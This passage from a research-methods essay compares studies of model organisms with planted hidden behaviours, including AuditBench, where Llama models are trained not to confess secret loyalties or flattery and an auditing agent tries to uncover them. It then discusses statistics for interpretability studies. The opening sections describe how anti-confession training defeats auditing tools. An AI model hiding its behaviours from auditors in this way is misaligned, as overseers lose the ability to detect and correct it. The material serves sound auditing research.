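Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text reliably weakened the traces. They added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact, and just 4,000 made a clear difference in all three models they tested. Szablewski and colleagues used a higher proportion of unrelated text than that, but the effect was inconsistent. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times.

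One reason for the disagreement is that the first study didn't hold the strength of the quirk constant. As the amount of ordinary text grew, training also instilled the false facts less strongly. This drop was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces disappeared almost immediately. It was much smaller in the other two models, so it probably explains only part of the effect.

Matching how often the models show the quirk creates the opposite problem, because Szablewski and colleagues often did this by giving the mixed models more quirk data. The mixed cake model trained on preference pairs was given about 6,750 quirk examples, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The extra examples may have restored some of the traces that the unrelated data removed.

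The studies also differed in the amount of narrow training. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents, while the document-trained cake models in the other study were trained on at most 1,440, including unrelated text. If the traces come from overfitting, the unrelated data had less overfitting to prevent in the cake models. The detection methods differed too. The logit lens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues used, did tend to give lower scores for the mixed models whenever the scores were above the noise.

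The two results are compatible. Adding varied text to a fixed set of narrow documents makes the quirk harder to find, but a model trained on the mixture isn't necessarily harder to interpret than one trained only on narrow documents if both show the quirk equally often.

### Do the same tools win on every model?

Szablewski and colleagues scored their four interpretability methods on different scales, so the scores can't show which method is best. A benchmark can only show that if it gives every method the same job. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, two ways of instilling them (demonstrations or documents), and two kinds of training against confessing. One kind uses supervised examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the other,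 called KTO, also penalises answers that confess.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Averaged over the tools, it found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on models trained with documents and the supervised method, but in 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. The next table shows how many percentage points access to the model's internals added to or took from the agent's success rate, compared with chatting alone, averaged over five tools.

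| | Supervised | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The agent did better without these tools on the models trained with KTO. A researcher who had tested only the first cell would have concluded that the tools help.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behaviour but did not match it across models, so the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% may partly reflect how often the models showed their behaviours. Models trained on documents also confessed more readily. Half of the demonstration data was ordinary conversations, while the documents were all about the behaviour, so the training method is confounded with whether ordinary data was mixed in.

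These problems affect the comparison of tools less, because the agent investigated the same models with and without each tool. But a tool might help more when a behaviour is stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed the tools on 12 models that had all received the supervised training, which may have put the tools at a disadvantage on KTO models.

In both studies, training affects how easily a quirk can be found. *The Model Organism Lottery* shows that differences remain when quirks are about equally frequent. *AuditBench* shows that how much a tool helps can depend on the training. The second finding matters more to someone choosing between tools, because a training method that lowered every tool's score by the same amount would not change which tool is best.

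### What does a benchmark have to vary?

A benchmark should pair every quirk with every way of making the training data. Three quirks and the three kinds of data from *The Model Organism Lottery* would give nine combinations, and researchers could tell whether a method has trouble with a quirk, such as Italian food, or with a kind of data, such as rewritten answers. The benchmark should also include several training methods and base models. It should have at least one integrated model for each quirk, since a test set of narrowly fine-tuned models may reward methods that detect overfitting.

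Researchers should make quirk strength a factor with several levels, so that they can compare an interpretability method's scores both at equal strength and as strength changes. They should report every model's general abilities, because the quirk rate alone doesn't show whether a model can still hold a conversation. They should also develop their tools on models trained with some methods and test them on models trained with others.

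The useful comparison is whether one interpretability method beats another in most cells, with a baseline that only chats with the model counted among the methods. An average over the cells could hide a reversal like the one in *AuditBench*.

Passing such a test shows only that a method can find planted quirks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally, and scores tools by how much they help an agent predict what a model will do. Researchers can check predictions without planting anything, so a benchmark could include both ordinary models and model organisms and test whether the same methods do well on both.

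## How many models, seeds and tasks does a general claim need?

A benchmark with three planted quirks and two base models can show which interpretability method works best on those quirks and models. Whether the same method would work best on other quirks and models depends on how well the sample represents them. Psychologists have argued about this sampling problem since the 1970s, because they tested many people but drew conclusions about language from a few dozen words.

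### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common way of analysing language experiments. Suppose 40 people read 20 common words and 20 rare ones, and they take longer on the rare words. Researchers would check whether the difference was consistent across people. If it was, they could expect other people to be slower on the same 20 rare words. But they usually concluded that people read rare words more slowly in general, although those 20 words might have been slow for another reason, such as awkward spelling. Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

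The remedy combines two tests. F₁ averages over the words and treats the people as a sample, while F₂ averages over the people and treats the words as a sample. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

The combined test statistic is large only if F₁ and F₂ are both large. In an example from Schuurman (2011), an effect was significant by F₁ and nearly significant by F₂, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.195. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that F₁ or F₂ alone can in extreme cases produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. The combined test can miss real effects when the words differ little.

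Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, defended simpler analyses. In Schuurman's summary, they argued that F₁ is badly biased when each condition has its own randomly chosen words, but good enough when researchers match the words carefully or use every word in every condition, as they often do. Similarly, if two language models receive identical prompts, neither has an easier set, but the difference between them could still change with other prompts.

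Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2020) broadened Clark's argument. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise over them. Of the 38 commentaries published on the paper, one objected that random effects would not solve the problem, and another denied that there was a crisis.

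Interpretability studies usually have plenty of prompts and very few models. Running 100,000 prompts through GPT-2 small can establish a lot about that model, but we wouldn't learn anything about other models by running more. Méloux and colleagues treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation, and they estimated a component's average importance over a population of prompts in one fixed model. Resampling the prompts can't show how much a circuit would change in another model.

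### The uncertainty of a general average

Statisticians call an effect fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the study, and random if they treat those levels as a sample from a larger population. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that stimuli are often random effects because researchers could have shown others and want their conclusions to cover those too. A mixed model contains both kinds of effect.

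Suppose a researcher disables one type of attention head in M models and measures how much each model's preference for the right answer falls, on T tasks with P prompts each. With models and tasks as random effects, a single measurement is

y_mtp = μ + a_m + b_t + (ab)_mt + e_mtp

These are the terms of the two-factor model from the section on crossed designs, but a_m, b_t and (ab)_mt are now random draws, each with its own variance. The general claim is about μ, the average effect over all the models and tasks in the two populations. The researcher estimates it by the mean of all the measurements, ȳ, whose variance is

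Var(ȳ) = σ²_model/M + σ²_task/T + σ²_interaction/(MT) + σ²_residual/(MTP)

The table compares three ways of collecting 4,000 measurements, using invented variances of 0.04 for models, 0.09 for tasks, 0.02 for their interaction and 0.25 for the residual.

| Design | Prompts per cell | Variance from models | From tasks | From interaction | From prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
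| 1 model, 4 tasks | 1,000 | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | 0.0050 | 0.00006 | 0.26 |
| 10 models, 4 tasks | 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0225 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| 10 models, 20 tasks | 20 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.09 |

A researcher who counted only prompts would report a standard error of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.008, for all three designs. The first design's actual standard error is 0.26, about 33 times larger, and it would stay there even with a million prompts per cell.

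The researcher can't detect this from the first design's data, because one model provides no information about variation between models. If the researcher treated the four tasks as a sample, the estimated standard error would be about 0.17, which would leave out the remaining uncertainty.

The variances also show how to divide a fixed number of cells between models and tasks. The standard error is smallest when the ratio of models to tasks is about σ²_model/σ²_task, here 4 to 9. With 200 cells, that means nine or ten models and about 21 tasks, so the third design is close to the best possible. In practice, adding a model usually takes more resources than adding a task, which favours fewer models and more tasks.

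### Which effects should be random?

Some recent studies of language models use mixed-effects models, but few treat the language models themselves as a sample. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) applies a mixed-effects model to a mechanistic analysis of how two language models handle singular and plural, with model and interpretability method as fixed effects and layer as a random effect. Treating the model as a fixed effect suits a claim about those two models. But layers are an awkward random effect because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, and treating them as independent probably makes the standard errors too small.

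An analysis can also include models as a random effect without accounting for how much a condition's effect varies between them, which is the variation that matters for a general claim. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which examines whether language models' self-assessments predict their performance, uses a random intercept for each model. The intercept allows some models to have higher values overall, but a random slope is needed to allow a condition's effect to differ between models.

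*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests adding random slopes when the condition varies within the sampled units. For example, comparing each model before and after an ablation cancels differences in overall score between models, but the ablation's effect can still vary from model to model. Without a random slope for that effect, the standard error will usually be too small for a claim about models outside the sample.

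### When there are only a few levels

Two or three models are enough to fit a mixed model, but they give a very poor estimate of how much models vary. The table shows this for normally distributed effects. The multiplier is the number of standard errors that a 95% interval extends on either side of the average. It would be 1.96 if the variance were known.

| Levels sampled | Multiplier | True standard deviation, relative to the estimate |
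|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.45 to 32 times |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.76 to 1.5 times |

Suppose the average effect in the invented experiment is 0.40. With ten models and four tasks, most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. The right multiplier for the standard error is about 2.8, which gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.85 that includes zero. With twenty tasks, the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.59.

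When a study includes only a few models, software may also estimate the variance between them as exactly zero. A researcher could take this as evidence that models don't differ, when the sample was too small to measure the difference. If a factor has only two or three levels, it is usually better to treat it as fixed and limit the claim to those levels.

The number of levels of a factor can matter more than the number of models. Trott found that attention to the previous token appears earlier in larger Pythia models, based on 36 models with nine seeds at each of four sizes. Nine seeds are enough to describe each size well, but a general claim about the effect of size still rests on only four sizes.

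### How many seeds are enough?

How many models, seeds and tasks a general claim needs depends on what the researcher measures. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) showed this in *Memory or a Clock?* with small networks that learned to find a red ball in a grid world. One architecture was an LSTM, and the other was a plain feed-forward network, which can't remember earlier steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained each architecture with 30 seeds, tested every network on the same 64 maps, and repeated the tests three times with new random choices of action.

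The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of tests and the feed-forward network in 58.9%. Reveron-Fonseca used the variance components to calculate how many pairs of seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, with one test per map. The last column is for a yes-or-no verdict, based on a threshold, on whether the network had "acquired" the task.

| True difference | Pairs needed for success rate | Pairs needed for verdict |
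|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 percentage points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 percentage points | 43 | 369 |

The verdict needs far more seeds because 76% of its variation came from randomness in the tests. Rerunning the tests on the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. Interpretability researchers make similar yes-or-no judgments when they decide whether a head is an induction head or a model has a circuit, and a continuous score loses less information.

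The figure of three pairs is too low because the calculation assumes a normal distribution. With three pairs, a t-test would detect a 20-point difference only about 40% of the time. The main comparisons in *Memory or a Clock?* use a sign-flip test, which reverses the signs of the differences in every possible way and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs allow eight patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25, and getting it below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

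These numbers also apply only to the 64 maps. A researcher needs 21 pairs of seeds to estimate the gap between the architectures within 5 points on those maps, but 178 pairs to estimate it that closely for maps in general. Estimating the feed-forward network's own success rate on new maps would take more maps, because with only 64, the variation between maps alone causes more error than the target allows, however many seeds are used.

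### Where does the variation come from?

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used variance component analysis, which fits a mixed model to find which parts of an experiment cause the most variation. They examined a new way of fine-tuning a language model to write summaries. In their rerun, the best version of the new method beat the best of the old one, 44.72 to 44.15 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. Across all 30 combinations of five seeds, two kinds of noise and three values of λ, which sets the strength of a penalty during training, the new method's average fell to 41.06, well below the old method's average.

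The λ setting accounted for 15.0% of the variation in the new method's scores, compared with 0.7% for the seed and 0.3% for the kind of noise. More seeds would not have exposed the problem. The 15.0% applies only to the three values of λ tested, and a wider range could have given a larger share.

Most of the remaining variation, 55.8% of the total, was between the texts that the models summarised. Hagmann and colleagues use such a share as a reliability coefficient:

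φ = σ²_object / (σ²_object + σ²_error)

The objects are whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, and the error includes every other source of variation. In interpretability, the objects would often be models. In the invented experiment with attention heads, a single measurement distinguishes between models with a reliability of 0.04/0.40, or 10%. Averaging over twenty tasks with twenty prompts each raises the reliability to 87%.

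### Resampling seeds and examples

Mixed models assume that the effects follow normal distributions, but the Multi-Bootstrap doesn't. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method along with 25 versions of BERT that differ in their seeds.

1. Make a table of scores with one row per test example and one column per seed.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are columns, at random and with replacement.
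3. Separately draw the same number of examples as there are rows, again with replacement.
4. Average the scores in the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from seeds and examples together.

To compare two kinds of model, the researcher calculates the difference between their average scores in each round. If the hypothesis is that one kind scores higher, the p-value is the share of rounds in which that kind's average is lower.

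If both results come from the same trained networks, for example before and after an ablation, researchers should pair the seeds by using the same drawn seeds for both. If each result has its own training runs, as with two architectures, they should draw the seeds separately. Either way, they should use the same drawn examples for both results.

Sellam and colleagues tried both designs on gender bias, which they measured as the correlation between a model's associations of pronouns with 60 occupations and US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. They then trained each BERT further on text with gendered pronouns swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. A test that paired each further-trained model with its original version gave a p-value of 0.001 for this drop.

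They also trained 25 new models on such text from the start. The average fell further, from 0.26 to 0.19, but these were separate runs, so they drew the seeds separately. The p-value was 0.132. It would have been 0.005 if they had resampled only the seeds, and 0.053 if only the occupations. The figure of 0.005 is a reasonable answer to the narrower question of whether new models would show less bias on the same 60 occupations.

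Giving two runs the same seed number doesn't make them a useful pair. Reveron-Fonseca paired the LSTMs and feed-forward networks this way. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the differences would have a standard deviation of about 12 if the paired scores were uncorrelated. The published interval for the average difference implies almost exactly that standard deviation, so the pairing added very little precision.

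For an interpretability finding, the table would contain probe scores or ablation effects. If a researcher trains several probes on each language model, the probes don't count as additional models. Sellam and colleagues recommend averaging the results of such repeated runs for each pretrained model before comparing models. The method also needs a fair number of seeds. Three seeds allow only ten different resamples, and with one seed the results would appear not to vary between seeds.

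### Models with a common ancestry

The variance formula assumes that models are independent draws, but many released models have the same training text, base model or developer. Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a standard solution, which splits each language's effect into a part for its family and a part for the language itself. For F equally represented model families, the model term in the formula becomes

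σ²_family/F + σ²_within/M

Suppose 0.03 of the 0.04 model variance in the invented experiment is between families. With twenty tasks, ten models from ten families give a standard error of 0.09, as before. Ten models from two families give 0.14, and adding more models from those two families would barely lower it. In the extreme case, all ten models are seeds of one recipe. They support a claim about that recipe, but count as only one model for a claim about other recipes.

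Several studies show that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did models with the same base architecture in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed.

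Comparing developers isn't always enough to find related models. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. PhyloLM estimates ancestry from outputs by treating prompts as genes and the beginnings of replies as variants of those genes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares its own measure with PhyloLM on 30 models and finds that the new measure adds information about which models fail together, so ancestry estimated this way doesn't capture everything that makes models alike.

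Correlated errors are weaker evidence of a common origin than they may seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can correlate even when forecasts are independent. If half the events happen, two forecasters whose guesses vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86. On multiple-choice questions, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random.

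*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using numerical estimates, and still finds average correlations of about 0.65 with robust measures. If the 15 models had independent biases, averaging their answers should have reduced the bias almost fourfold, but it hardly fell. Models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than others, and mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation.

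In a crossed mixed model, the task or prompt effect includes the difficulty of a question that is hard for every model, so the formula already accounts for it. Researchers have to measure family effects on the finding itself. Sun and Toneva found that IOI circuits were much more similar within the GPT-2 and Pythia families than between them, which is a good reason to count families as well as models.

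Comparisons between pairs of models are also not independent, because each model appears in many pairs. Trott used a regression to test what makes two models' trajectories similar, with 630 pairs formed from 36 models. An ordinary regression ignores this overlap and gives standard errors that are too small. Resampling whole models would avoid this.

### Many comparisons

A researcher who tests 20 independent effects at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of the effects is real. The Bonferroni correction, which *Beyond Confidence* uses for comparisons between task categories, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less strict because it multiplies only the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the previous one, it is raised to match. Reveron-Fonseca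 used Holm's correction for three planned comparisons and counted all three even though one experiment never took place.

With few seeds, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. If a sign-flip test is run on each of the 12 layers of a small model, a layer's Bonferroni-corrected p-value can fall below 0.05 only with at least nine pairs of seeds. For thousands of autoencoder features, researchers usually control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false positives among the effects they report.

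Corrections for multiple comparisons can't account for tests a researcher ran but didn't report. Reveron-Fonseca wrote down the main comparisons beforehand, set aside 64 maps for the final test, and labelled later comparisons as exploratory. An interpretability researcher could similarly use some seeds to choose which heads to study and test that choice on the rest.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

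To show that a finding doesn't depend on architecture, researchers need an equivalence test, in which the whole confidence interval for the effect of architecture has to lie within limits set beforehand. The interval for architecture among released vision models would fail this test because it is too wide. The usual version uses a 90% interval for a test at the 5% level.

Two results in *Memory or a Clock?* are easy to misread without a minimum effect size set in advance. The LSTM's advantage looked like a benefit of memory, but an LSTM can also count steps, which helps because each attempt ends after 32 steps and earlier success earns more. Reveron-Fonseca therefore gave a memory-free network of similar size the current step as an extra input. The LSTM's lead on new maps fell to 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0. That lead is statistically significant, but the interval rules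 out the lead of at least 15 points that the plan required to support the claim about memory.

Making the memory-free network wider without telling it the step improved its score by 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 5.8. This result isn't significant, although the estimate is almost the same as in the other experiment. If differences of up to 5 points counted as negligible, neither experiment would show equivalence, because both intervals extend beyond that limit.

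Equivalence tests need many seeds. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, a researcher needs about 50 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that two architectures with no true difference are within 5 points of each other. Architecture can also have opposite effects on two tasks that cancel out in the average, so a claim that architecture makes no difference needs an equivalence test for each task.

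### Are released models a sample of anything?

A standard error for "language models in general" assumes that the models were drawn at random from a population. Released models were not, and treating them as a random effect doesn't change that. Trott compares the problem to cognitive science's long overreliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

One answer is to limit the claim to a population that researchers can sample. They can draw seeds at random, so ten runs of a recipe are a random sample of what that recipe produces. A program that fills templates with random names likewise produces a random sample of prompts. Trott took this approach by studying seeds of a few Pythia models. The resulting claim is much narrower, but its standard error correctly measures the sampling uncertainty.

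Another approach is to choose architectures and training datasets that differ widely, and cross them. These won't represent all possible models, so if the finding appears in every cell, the argument for generality rests on how different the cells are. The argument is stronger if the researcher also correctly predicts the result for a new model family before testing it.

The third answer is to treat the models as fixed and limit the claim to them. *A validity-guided workflow* favours comparing models item by item when they answer the same questions, and basing the inference on the sample of items instead of the few models. It also warns that statistics borrowed from studies of people can change meaning. Variation between repeated runs of one language model, for example, reflects the randomness of its answers, not differences within a population. A fixed-effect claim is usually the most defensible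 for a study of three or four released models.

### What to report

Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit studies routinely resample their data and report how stable the circuit is. A study that makes a broader claim should also include:

- the population that each factor represents, and how the researcher chose the levels
- separate counts of model families, recipes, seeds, tasks, templates and prompts
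- the result for every cell, so that readers can see interactions and unusual runs
- variance components with intervals, when there are enough levels to estimate them
- all the comparisons, with any limits for important or negligible effects that the researcher set beforehand.

A claim should also state the method of analysis. *Case Studies*, a collection that grades published mechanistic findings on several kinds of validity, notes that the IOI circuit scores 87% when researchers replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages, but below 50% when they use a different replacement. A claim about that circuit should therefore name the replacement method as well as the model and the prompt templates.
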